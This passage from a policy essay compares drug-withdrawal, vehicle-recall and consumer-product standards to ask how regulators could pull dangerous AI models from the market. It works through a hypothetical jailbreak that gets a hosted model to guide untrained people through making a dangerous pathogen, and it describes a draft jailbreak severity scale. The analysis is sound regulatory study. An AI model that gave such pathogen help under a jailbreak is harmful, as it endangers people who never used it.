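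A worrying finding raises a serious question only if the regulator can connect it to some harm, even if the connection is uncertain. In the early 1970s the FDA found residues in meat of DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to livestock. It had used a test method that it hadn't yet approved, so it couldn't rely on the automatic ban on residues of cancer-causing drugs and had to argue that DES was no longer shown to be safe. A court rejected the withdrawal. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the agency hadn't sufficiently investigated how the residues related to safety. The FDA later held the hearing it had skipped, and the "merely suggestive" standard comes from its commissioner's 1979 decision on DES.

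The burden of proof stays with the maker because the company had to show that the drug was safe, on the evidence then available, to get it approved. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires full study reports for this. When new evidence raises serious doubts, the FDA reconsiders whether the drug is safe, and the company must again show that it is.

By this standard, the FDA could probably have started proceedings against Vioxx in 2001. The excess of heart attacks in the VIGOR trial was suggestive, and Merck had no trial that could prove its naproxen explanation. The company could still have argued that fewer stomach bleeds made up for the risk. The FDA might have lost that argument, but the burden of proof was not the reason it didn't start proceedings.

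Companies often withdraw a product before any hearing on the evidence, as Merck did. The FDA's regulation encourages this by letting the agency tell a company that a problem looks serious enough to justify removal, and ask it to waive its hearing and withdraw the product. If the company agrees, the FDA publishes a short summary of both sides' views of the reasons for withdrawal. A company that expects to bear the burden of proof at a hearing has more reason to agree.

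### Easier grounds after accelerated approval

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as the disappearance of tuberculosis bacteria from patients' sputum, if that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may withdraw such an approval by a faster procedure on any of four grounds:

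- The company doesn't carry out a required follow-up study with due diligence.
- The study fails to verify the benefit.
- Other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective.
- The company distributes false or misleading promotional material.

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Accelerated approval*, reports that the FDA gained new authority to set conditions for confirmatory trials and new procedures for withdrawal. The old text, in the U.S. Code (2013), already let the FDA withdraw approval if a company neglected a required study or the study failed, but the FDA had to offer the company an informal hearing. The company now gets a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA must also set the conditions of any required study by the date of approval, which may include enrollment targets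 and a completion date. A company that ignores these conditions risks losing its approval for lack of diligence. In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA interprets diligence as committing enough resources to finish the trial quickly.

On these grounds, the regulator can avoid much of the scientific argument. A trial can fail to verify a benefit because it was too small, and the drug may still work, but the company took that risk when it accepted early approval. The equivalent rule for biologic products, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also lets the FDA withdraw approval if experience on the market shows that the restrictions it attached are "inadequate to ensure safe use". This ground could suit AI because the regulator can act when a safeguard has failed, without having to prove that the product was a mistake from the start.

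### The General Motors wheels

To order a vehicle recall, the government must prove on the balance of probabilities that there is a defect and that it poses an unreasonable risk. Congress left "defect" largely undefined, and the word got its meaning from two disputes with General Motors in the 1970s.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) concerned an optional wheel on GM pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. GM had fitted about 810,000 of these wheels to about 200,000 trucks, and some of the wheels broke suddenly on the road. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. Its statistician projected that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, especially with camper bodies.

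The court held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and poor maintenance that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. The court rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, and GM's argument that only failures in trucks that owners had loaded according to the manual should count.

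A "significant" number of failures means only one that isn't trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safety. It doesn't need to be, and normally won't be, a substantial percentage of the parts produced. The projected 1,503 failures were roughly one wheel in 540, and the 436 in the sworn statements were about one in 1,860. GM never denied that the number was significant.

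The court also made causation easier to prove. When a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, and the court presumes that they happened in normal operation. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving gross abuse that it couldn't have foreseen, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. GM had trouble with this defense because its own lawyer had said that everybody knows trucks are sometimes overloaded, and a company brochure showed a similar truck carrying a camper. A plate on every truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, though with these wheels the true limit was between 5,500 and 6,700. But some owners had clearly far exceeded the limit, so the court sent the case back for trial.

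GM had already written to owners about the dangers of overloading. The court held that these letters didn't satisfy the law, because in them GM warned about certain uses but never admitted that the wheel had a defect. An AI developer presumably couldn't satisfy such a law just by forbidding dangerous uses in its terms of service.

### The Cadillac steering arms

The second dispute was about how dangerous a defect has to be. A car's pitman arm links the steering shaft to the parts that turn the front wheels. In Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960 it could snap, and the driver then lost control of the steering. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for these models, about six times as many as for the models of either the previous or the following two years. The excess was roughly one arm for every 13 cars.

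GM conceded the defect but argued that the arms broke only during parking and other slow maneuvers, when losing steering was harmless. The trial judge found for GM. The cars were 15 years old and had covered about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from a broken arm. GM's expert put the chance of a death in the cars' remaining years at less than 1%.

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the government could demonstrate an unreasonable risk of accidents without evidence of any injury. The court relied on undisputed facts about replacement sales, failures on the road, and the loss of control that followed.

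Judge Leventhal, who had written the opinion on the wheels, agreed that the judgment for GM couldn't stand but would have given the company another chance to prove that the failures were harmless. His partial dissent isn't binding, but it covers evidence in more detail than the majority's paragraph does. GM's expert had relied on 64 confirmed failures from the company's complaint file, two of which had led to minor accidents. GM had excluded complaints it couldn't confirm, including about 19 accidents. Replacement sales suggested thousands of failures, and GM had never asked its dealers or customers what happened in them. Leventhal thought a shortage of complaints was poor evidence of safety when the company could have investigated and didn't.

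He gave much more weight to the case of one driver, Karen Arbuckle. Her steering had failed during a turn at 10 to 15 miles an hour, and her Cadillac had crossed an oncoming lane that happened to be empty. He argued that a single real case has special significance when experts disagree about whether something can happen. He also thought tests could reveal a systematic defect if they showed that failure was likely in normal conditions. If the car had been newer, he would have enforced the order without waiting for people to be hurt or killed.

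A decade later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) still relied on both rulings to define a defect. The government lost that case, which was about brakes that allegedly locked too early. In the same dispute, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) had stressed that the failures must result from the defect. That is harder to show for a skid than for a broken wheel, because drivers skid in every kind of car. It is similarly hard to show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

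### The burdens compared

For most other consumer products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop sales and to repair, replace or refund a product that presents a "substantial product hazard". This usually means a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The commission considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective units sold and the severity of the risk. Under its rules, even one defective unit can be enough if the possible injury is serious.

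| Test | What the authority must show | Who loses if the evidence stays unclear | Needs an earlier approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug is unsafe | Data showing that it is unsafe in its approved use | The authority | Yes |
| Drug is no longer shown to be safe | New evidence that raises serious questions | The maker | Yes |
| Drug lacks evidence of effect | New information that leaves too little good evidence | The maker | Yes |
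| Untrue statement | A false statement of a material fact in the application | The authority | Yes |
| Imminent hazard | A danger too urgent to wait for a hearing | The maker, at least until the hearing | Yes |
| Accelerated approval | A neglected or failed study, doubts about safety or effect, or misleading promotion | Usually the maker | Yes |
| Vehicle defect | A significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk | The authority, except on gross abuse | No |
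| Substantial product hazard | A defect that creates a substantial risk of injury | The authority | No |

None of these tests requires the regulator to wait for a death or injury. But the only tests that clearly put the burden of proof on the maker are in drug law, and they apply only to products that have already been approved.

### What has been enough in practice

Vioxx left the market after a placebo-controlled trial, but most withdrawn medicines were removed on much weaker evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) draws on regulators' records, reference works and medical journals to identify prescription medicines that regulators or companies withdrew because of side effects, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. It grades the best evidence available before each medicine's first withdrawal.

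| Best evidence available | Medicines | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomized trials | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomized studies with a comparison or follow-up | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports and similar studies | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works | 56 | 12% |

Case reports have become a less common basis for withdrawal. Of the 462 withdrawn medicines in the study, 85% of those launched in the 1950s were withdrawn because of case reports, compared with only 9 of the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008. Animal studies were the basis for 49 of the 462 withdrawals.

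Withdrawals based on weak evidence could still take years. The median time from the first published report of a side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the medicines took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Onakpoya and colleagues found that an earlier first report didn't lead to a quicker response. The gap between launch and withdrawal had narrowed mainly because doctors were reporting side effects sooner. The researchers suspect that the remaining delay came partly from the difficulty of establishing that a drug had caused the side effect.

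Countries also reached different conclusions about the same medicines. Only 43 of the 462 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. Some of these differences may not reflect disagreement, because a drug sold in only one country can only be withdrawn there, and the researchers didn't know where each medicine had been sold. But they also found far fewer withdrawals per country in Africa, where many regulators lack the staff and systems to monitor side effects.

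The study covers only withdrawn medicines, so it doesn't show how many stayed on sale despite similar case reports. There must be many, because fewer than 2% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. The study also mixes regulators' orders with companies' own decisions, which didn't have to meet any legal test. Even so, regulators and companies have been willing to act without proof from trials. A low standard of proof makes withdrawal possible, but the decision to withdraw has often taken years.

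### A dangerous model with no known victims

In a hypothetical case, a developer has offered a hosted model to the public for six months when government testers find a jailbreak short enough to copy from a web page. Once jailbroken, the model guides people with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. The jailbreak works in 40 of 50 attempts. Nobody knows of any attack or injury involving the model.

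The developer would no doubt stress the model's clean six-month record, but that record is very weak evidence that the model is safe. A model with a 10% chance each year of enabling an attack would still have about a 95% chance of going six months without one. GM lost even though its record of 24 billion miles was much stronger evidence.

Under the vehicle test, the government would first have to prove a defect. The better candidate is the safeguard that should have blocked the biology answers, since a model that answers questions correctly isn't failing in any ordinary sense. The safeguard failed in 80% of attempts, and every user gets the same one, so the fault is in every unit. The jailbreak would probably count as foreseeable misuse, at least once it was public, because developers know that people attempt jailbreaks. A developer could more plausibly claim gross abuse if the attack had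 taken a team of experts several months. It could also argue that competitors' safeguards fail just as often, since the court compared failure rates with those of similar parts.

However, the wheels and steering arms had broken on the road, while all the failures here come from tests. Leventhal would have accepted tests, but the majority in the steering case didn't have to decide whether they were enough. A careful regulator would therefore look for the same failure in the developer's usage logs. One real user who got past the safeguard would matter as Arbuckle's accident did. So would the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, if the question were whether models attack real systems. With evidence like that, the model would probably meet the vehicle standard for a defect. With tests alone, the outcome is uncertain, and the government would bear the risk of losing. Even if the government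 won, it might get only a repair to the safeguard, because the usual remedy for a vehicle defect is to fix it.

The consumer-product test suits the case somewhat better, because a very severe risk can justify a withdrawal even when there are few failures. The government would still have to prove a defect, and it's doubtful whether a hosted AI model is a consumer product.

Suppose that an agency like the FDA had approved the model. The agency couldn't withdraw it as ineffective, because the problem is that it works too well. The agency could easily prove an untrue statement if the developer had said that the model lacked this ability when its own tests showed otherwise, but not if the developer had made an honest mistake. To show that the model was unsafe, the agency could rely on tests, which section 505(e) expressly allows, but it would have to prove that the ability was likely to lead to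 harm in use. That is much harder than proving that the ability exists. The health secretary's counterpart could order an emergency suspension if they judged the danger too urgent to wait for a hearing, even if no one had been hurt.

The agency could most easily argue that the model was no longer shown to be safe. The testers' result is new evidence and at least suggests harm. Under the DES ruling, the agency would have to explain how the ability could hurt people, but that isn't difficult with a pathogen. The developer would then have to show that the model was safe, perhaps by proving that its instructions don't work in a real laboratory or that a new safeguard holds. If the agency had approved the model on condition that certain safeguards worked, it could use something like the rule for biologic products and cite the 40 successful jailbreaks.

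This argument requires a prior approval. Under section 505(e), the regulator compares new evidence with "the evidence available" at approval, and judges safety under the conditions of use in the approved application. An unapproved model has neither that evidence nor agreed conditions of use. No regulator has found it safe, so there is no finding for new test results to undermine.

If a legislature copied the words "not shown to be safe" from drug law into a law on AI, they would apply to every unapproved model from its first day on the market, including harmless ones. A regulator could then order almost any model offline without new evidence, because its developer had never proved the model safe, even though no law had required that proof. Courts would probably respond by demanding evidence of danger, which would move the burden of proof back to the government.

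A law could place the burden of proof on developers without requiring full approval. It could require a developer to file a statement before release listing the dangerous tasks its model can't perform with the safeguards on, together with the tests behind that claim. If later tests raised serious questions about the claim, the developer would have to defend it or withdraw the model. This would work only for dangers the statement covered, so the legislature would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

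## Weighing harm against benefit

A product can do harm and still be worth keeping on the market. Chemotherapy makes people very ill, but doctors prescribe it because untreated cancer is usually worse. Since every drug can hurt somebody, the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients and uses on its label. Regulators call this judgment a *benefit-risk assessment*.

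### How the FDA weighs a drug

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains the form the agency's reviewers fill in. The form has a row for each of four topics and a final row for the overall conclusion. For each topic, reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other.

FDA reviewers first consider how severe the condition the drug treats is, how it progresses, and what troubles patients most. A risk of liver failure may be acceptable in a drug for a deadly cancer but not in one for hay fever. Reviewers then look at current treatments, including how well they work and which patients they don't help. The FDA tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease.

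Reviewers then ask how large, certain and lasting the benefit is, and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients, such as survival, or only a laboratory value. A drug with a modest average effect can still help a few people a great deal. On the risk side, reviewers consider how severe and common each harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether doctors can predict it or catch it early. The same row covers ways to manage the risk, because a risk that doctors can manage counts for less. These range from a warning on the label to a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which sets conditions such as certification for prescribers.

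Every row of the FDA's benefit-risk framework involves uncertainty, and the agency gives it no fixed weight. It accepts more doubt about a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than about a drug for a mild condition with several. The same ambiguous safety signal could therefore be tolerable for one drug but not for another. The FDA calls the result a qualitative, subjective judgment, which calculations can inform but don't determine.

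The FDA also weighs harm against benefit for the patient population as a whole. Some patients may accept a risk that the agency considers too high for the group, and a withdrawal takes the drug away from them. The FDA tries to avoid this by narrowing the label to patients who benefit most or face the least danger, but that works only if doctors can identify those patients.

After approval, the agency looks at how doctors use the drug in practice and what alternatives have become available. A drug may therefore no longer be worth keeping on the market once a safer competitor arrives, even if nobody has learned anything new about the drug itself.

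### From a relative risk to extra cases

Studies usually report harm as a relative risk, which can't be weighed against a benefit until someone works out how common the harm would be without the drug. The conversion is simple:

extra cases per 1,000 users = 1,000 × baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

Doubling a risk of 1 in a million adds one case per million users, while doubling a risk of 1 in 50 adds 20,000.

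*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports on RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. The trial's 4,447 patients were already taking one of two older treatments, metformin or a sulfonylurea. The researchers randomly assigned 2,220 patients to add Avandia and 2,227 to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together. Over an average of 5.5 years, heart failure hospitalized or killed 61 patients in the Avandia group and 29 in the other group.

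The comparison group had about 12,250 patient-years of follow-up (2,227 × 5.5), so its rate was about 2.4 cases per 1,000 patients a year. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that takes time into account, was 2.10. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.10 gives 2.6 extra cases per 1,000 patients a year (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.1), or one for about every 385 patients.

The benefit was that patients on Avandia had lower average blood sugar after five years. This matters mainly because diabetes can lead to kidney failure, blindness and early death. To make up for the extra heart failure, better blood sugar control would have to prevent 2.6 equally serious complications per 1,000 patients each year, beyond what the older drugs prevent. If a regulator thinks going blind is twice as bad as a hospital stay for heart failure, preventing 1.3 cases of blindness would be enough. That weighting is a judgment,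 and two careful regulators could reach different ones.

As with Vioxx, the total harm from Avandia also depends on who takes it. Withholding it from patients already at high risk of heart failure would prevent a lot of harm while leaving it available to most users.

### Why Bextra went and Celebrex stayed

After Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, the FDA reviewed the remaining painkillers of the same class, including Pfizer's Bextra and Celebrex. In their memo for the agency, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) recommended withdrawing Bextra and keeping Celebrex, although the evidence of heart damage didn't clearly favor either drug.

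The strongest evidence against Celebrex came from a National Cancer Institute trial. Compared with placebo, the hazard ratio for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 2.5 at the lower dose and 3.4 at the higher. But a nearly identical trial found a ratio of only 1.1, and preliminary results from a third showed no increase. Bextra had no long-term trials. In two short trials, it roughly doubled the risk of such events in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery.

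Jenkins and Seligman concluded that they couldn't rank the drugs by heart risk or show that older painkillers such as ibuprofen were safer. They therefore recommended treating the risk as common to the whole group, apart from aspirin, until better trials showed otherwise. All the prescription versions would carry a prominent boxed warning on the label. They wrote that the heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawing Bextra.

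A second danger, severe skin reactions, counted against Bextra. The drug already had a boxed warning for them, and the FDA had received reports of seven deaths. Other drugs in the class could cause these reactions, but the reporting rate appeared higher for Bextra. The reactions occurred after both short and long use, in people with and without a history of sulfa allergy, so doctors couldn't easily avoid them by choosing patients carefully. More than 20 similar painkillers were on the market, and no study had shown that Bextra did anything better than the others. The memo contrasts Bextra with Toradol, which also had a boxed warning but was the only drug of its type that doctors could inject for pain.

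The case for Celebrex was weaker than this contrast suggests. Its main selling point was that it was gentler on the stomach, but a trial in about 8,000 patients had found no reduction in serious bleeding. Jenkins and Seligman relied partly on the common belief that patients respond differently to different painkillers, though they admitted that no controlled trials supported it. Rheumatologists on the FDA's advisory panel used much the same argument to defend Bextra. The panel voted 31 to 1 that Celebrex's overall profile supported keeping it on the market. It also voted in Bextra's favor, by 17 to 13 with two abstentions. The FDA still asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and the company agreed to suspend sales.

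The decision was reasonable even though seven deaths is a small number for a widely used medicine. A small extra risk is enough to justify withdrawing a drug when patients have many substitutes and the drug has no known advantage over them. A drug with the same side effects and no substitute would probably have stayed on sale.

### Avandia on two continents

Avandia's heart failure risk was known when the drug went on sale, but the later controversy was about heart attacks. In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a relative risk. According to NEJM Clinician, about 0.6% of patients in the trials had heart attacks. If that had been the rate without Avandia, the drug would have caused about 2.6 extra heart attacks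 per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 5.9. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was higher, at 1.64, but just short of statistical significance.

Similar analyses by the FDA and the manufacturer agreed with this one, according to *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012). FDA staff still disagreed about what to do. The drug safety office wanted Avandia off the market because it considered the possible harm serious enough to outweigh the doubts about it. The office that approves new drugs thought the evidence was too weak for a withdrawal. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, sided with the approval office and added a boxed warning.

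RECORD's final results came out in 2009 and didn't settle the argument. In the trial, 321 patients on Avandia and 323 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized from cardiovascular causes, a hazard ratio of 0.99. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. Doctors and patients also knew who was taking Avandia, and one FDA scientist thought the agency would have rejected the trial's design if it had reviewed it beforehand.

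In July 2010, an FDA panel voted 20 to 12 to keep Avandia available, according to the Associated Press' *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill* (2010). Ten of the 20 wanted limits on its use. On September 23, American regulators restricted Avandia, and the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending it. The European agency had already barred the drug for people with heart failure and restricted its use in people with heart disease, and it couldn't find any further measure that would reduce the risk. The suspension would last until the company produced convincing data that some group of patients benefited on balance.

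The FDA kept Avandia on sale with restrictions under a REMS. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* quotes a memo in which Woodcock called the evidence of heart risk "not robust or consistent", but added that no reliable evidence refuted the warning signs. She also noted that Actos, the other approved drug of this type, didn't appear to carry the same risk.

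The FDA's commissioner said the European agency had reached similar conclusions about Avandia's safety, and attributed the different outcomes to the agencies' different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest find this explanation incomplete. The FDA's decision implied that some patients would still benefit on balance from the drug, whereas the European agency said it couldn't identify any such patients. They conclude that the weight each agency gave to benefits and risks was mainly subjective.

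The FDA lifted the main restrictions in 2013, after researchers reexamined the data from the RECORD trial and found nearly the same result for deaths, heart attacks and strokes as the original analysis. Woodcock said the agency's concern was "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014). In 2015, the FDA ended the rest of the program, saying the data had not shown more heart attacks on Avandia than on the standard drugs (FDA, 2015).

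In hindsight, the milder American measure fits the evidence on heart attacks better. The European suspension still wasn't clearly a mistake, since RECORD had confirmed the extra heart failure and also found more bone fractures, mainly in women. Patients in Europe also had other diabetes drugs, and when good substitutes are available, suspending a drug that later looks safer does patients relatively little harm.

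### Marginal risk and the missing safe alternative

A regulator could fill in the FDA's form for an AI model. The tasks people use the model for would replace the medical condition, other models and tools would replace the current treatments, and safeguards would count as risk management. The benefit row would be hard to complete without a fixed list of uses.

The same ability can also be both a benefit and a danger. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the June 2026 order took offline. Finding a flaw in software lets a defender fix it and may help an attacker exploit it. Drug reviewers have a similar problem when the action that makes a medicine work also causes a side effect.

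People debating AI usually frame the question about alternatives in terms of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 1.2% a year with a model on the market and 1.0% without it. The model's marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points. Attackers might use the model in most attacks, but without it they would usually have used another tool.

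Alternatives favor withdrawing an AI model only if they provide its benefit without its danger, as a model of similar ability with stronger safeguards might. A patient who switches from Bextra to ibuprofen keeps the pain relief and avoids the extra risk of a skin reaction. With AI models, however, attackers can switch as well as honest users, so withdrawing one model changes little if its rivals are just as useful and just as dangerous.

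Critics of marginal risk object that regulators will never withdraw a model if they compare each one with its rivals. Suppose there are five equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% if at least one is available and 0.1% if none is. Removing any one model leaves the chance at 1%, so each has a marginal risk of zero, and its developer could truthfully say that withdrawing it would achieve nothing. Yet removing all five would cut the chance by nine-tenths.

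The comparison can also drift over time. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the worst one already available, no single release seems worth stopping, but after 20 releases the danger has grown by a factor of about 2.7.

The FDA faced a similar problem in 2005, when it couldn't show that any one painkiller was worse for the heart than the rest. It still compared the drugs with placebo where it could, put warnings on the whole class, and then asked whether any of them had an extra danger of its own. An AI regulator could likewise compare a group of similar models with a world in which none of them is available, and impose measures on the whole group. It could then use marginal risk to identify models that are worse than their peers.

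To remove a whole group of models, the regulator would need authority over every important developer, including foreign ones. The comparison would still have to include open-weight copies that nobody can recall, because attackers will have them whatever the regulator does. Users would also lose far more than if one model were removed, since they would have no equivalent to switch to. The objection is therefore strong if the regulator can act on only one company at a time, and weaker if it can act on all of them.

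### Harm to people who never used the product

The person who takes a medicine usually receives both its benefit and its harm. A patient can discuss the risk with a doctor, decide that it is worth taking, and stop if the drug doesn't help. Most FDA assessments concern the patients themselves, but some also consider effects on other people. For opioid painkillers, the agency considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed the drug, and for vaccines it considers the spread of disease.

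Some harm from AI models follows this pattern, such as when a chatbot worsens a user's depression. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen may never have used the model or agreed to any risk. Vehicles are a closer match for these harms, because a car with bad steering endangers its driver and everyone else on the road. When Karen Arbuckle's steering failed, for example, her Cadillac crossed an oncoming lane.

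When a model endangers people other than its users, a regulator can't rely on users to weigh the risk. Customers may want to keep a model that is excellent for them and dangerous for others, so their enthusiasm is evidence only of the benefit. Warnings are also less effective than they are for drugs. A boxed warning helps a patient avoid a danger, but a notice that a model can assist with cyberattacks doesn't protect a hospital from one, and it might attract customers who want to carry out attacks.

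Vehicles are an imperfect comparison for AI models. Steering arms break by accident, whereas people misuse AI models on purpose, which is closer to people getting opioids without a prescription. Cars also fail one at a time, so regulators can count the failures and act before the total grows very large. With an AI model, one incident could conceivably cause most of the harm.

### A small chance of a very large harm

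Suppose, for example, that withdrawing a model would cost its users $2 billion a year, after allowing for substitutes, and that keeping it on the market would add *p* to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the loss from such an attack would be $1 trillion.

The expected loss is *p* × $1 trillion a year, and on these numbers alone the regulator should withdraw the model if that exceeds $2 billion. The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the loss:

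$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year

| Added chance of the attack per year | Expected loss per year | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Withdraw |
| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | Either |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Keep |

Reasonable experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about this probability, and the right decision changes within that range. For heart failure on Avandia, by contrast, the upper end of the confidence interval was less than four times the lower end.

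Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. By the rule of three, ruling out an annual probability of attack above 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 years of use without an attack, either from one model or added up across similar models.

A regulator could average the experts' estimates of the probability of an attack. If one expert says 1 in 100, another says 1 in 10,000, and the regulator weights them equally, the average is about 1 in 200, and the regulator should withdraw the model. If the higher estimate gets a weight of only 10%, the average falls to about 1 in 900, and the regulator should keep the model. The decision changes at a weight of about 19%. The regulator therefore has to decide how much to trust the more worried expert, which may be just as hard as estimating the probability itself.

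The same threshold applies to a short suspension, because two months offline would give up a sixth of the yearly benefit and avoid a sixth of the yearly expected loss. If the higher estimate gets a 10% weight, a test that revealed which expert was right would be worth up to $800 million a year, because it would offer a 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of $8 billion. That is far more than most safety tests cost, although no existing test could fully settle the question.

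The benefit is uncertain too. If a safer replacement were due in two months, withdrawing the model would cost users only about $333 million. The break-even probability for withdrawing it, rather than keeping it in use for the whole year, would fall to 1 in 3,000.

Assuming the worst is a poor response to this doubt, because any model, even a harmless one, would fail if the imagined disaster were large enough. Carpenter and Ezell argue that anyone who imagines the worst outcome must also consider how people would respond to it. In this example, if vaccines and quarantine could cut the deaths from 100,000 to 10,000, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 50. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

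Even when nobody knows the probability, the calculation shows what each party must believe to justify its position. Someone who wants to keep this model on the market must believe that the added risk is below 1 in 500 a year, and others can ask why.

### Recall classes and jailbreak levels

Regulators also use simpler scales to describe how serious a danger is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes:

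- Class I: a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: temporary or reversible harm, or only a remote probability of serious harm.
- Class III: harm to health is unlikely.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners in Glasswing, its software security project. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores each on four criteria:

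- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The total score determines a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. Reviewers may raise a level if they think the total is too low for the danger, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

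The FDA's classes combine the severity of harm with its likelihood but leave out how many people a single failure could hurt, so they suit rare disasters poorly. A regulator might well call a 1 in 500 chance "remote", which would put the model in the example above in Class II, together with a batch of pills that causes a passing rash. Anthropic's scale does better here because breadth counts toward the score. However, adding up the criteria can underrate a jailbreak that is extremely powerful but secret and hard to use. A hostile government might find it anyway, so the power to raise a level is important.

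The two scales also differ in whether other products affect the rating. A contaminated medicine keeps its recall class even if a competitor's is contaminated too, because it is just as dangerous. Anthropic's capability gain measures marginal risk, so it changes as other tools improve. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

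That result makes sense for Log4Shell, since defenders now know what to look for. But the score would also fall if several rival models acquired the same dangerous ability, which would put the public in more danger. A regulator using the scale could record a second score against the tools available on a fixed date, so that a general rise in danger would still show.

Neither scale accounts for benefits or for how easily the developer could fix the problem, so a high rating can't by itself justify withdrawing a product. A critical jailbreak that a new classifier can block within a day may call for a repair, while a less severe one with no known fix may be a better reason to take the model offline.

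## Restricting or repairing a product instead of withdrawing it

When a product is dangerous enough to require action, a regulator can still keep it on the market by changing the warnings, removing one approved use, limiting who gets the product, or having the maker repair units already in use. Most users then keep most of the benefit. But these measures usually depend on doctors, pharmacists, drivers or customers changing their behavior, which they often fail to do.

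### Warnings and the loss of one approved use

A label change is the mildest measure, and the FDA's strongest version of it is the boxed warning. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on the heartburn drug Propulsid, which could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. The manufacturer also wrote to doctors. These steps had almost no effect on how doctors used the drug. At three sites that researchers later studied, 26%, 30% and 60% of users in the year before the change had one of the listed reasons not to take Propulsid. In the year after, 24%, 28% and 58% did. The company ended ordinary sales in 2000.

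Other warnings have had large effects, not all of them intended. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people on antidepressants. Doctors then prescribed the drugs to fewer young people, and researchers still argue about how many went without needed treatment.

The FDA can also remove one approved use and leave the others. In February 2008 it gave Genentech's cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. In the trial behind that decision, adding Avastin to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel delayed tumor growth by a median of 5.5 months, but the women didn't live significantly longer. Two later trials, which mostly paired Avastin with other chemotherapy, found delays of roughly one to three months and again no clear gain in survival. Avastin can cause severe high blood pressure, bleeding, and holes in the stomach or intestines. The FDA's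 commissioner revoked the breast cancer approval in November 2011 because the trials had not verified a benefit worth those risks.

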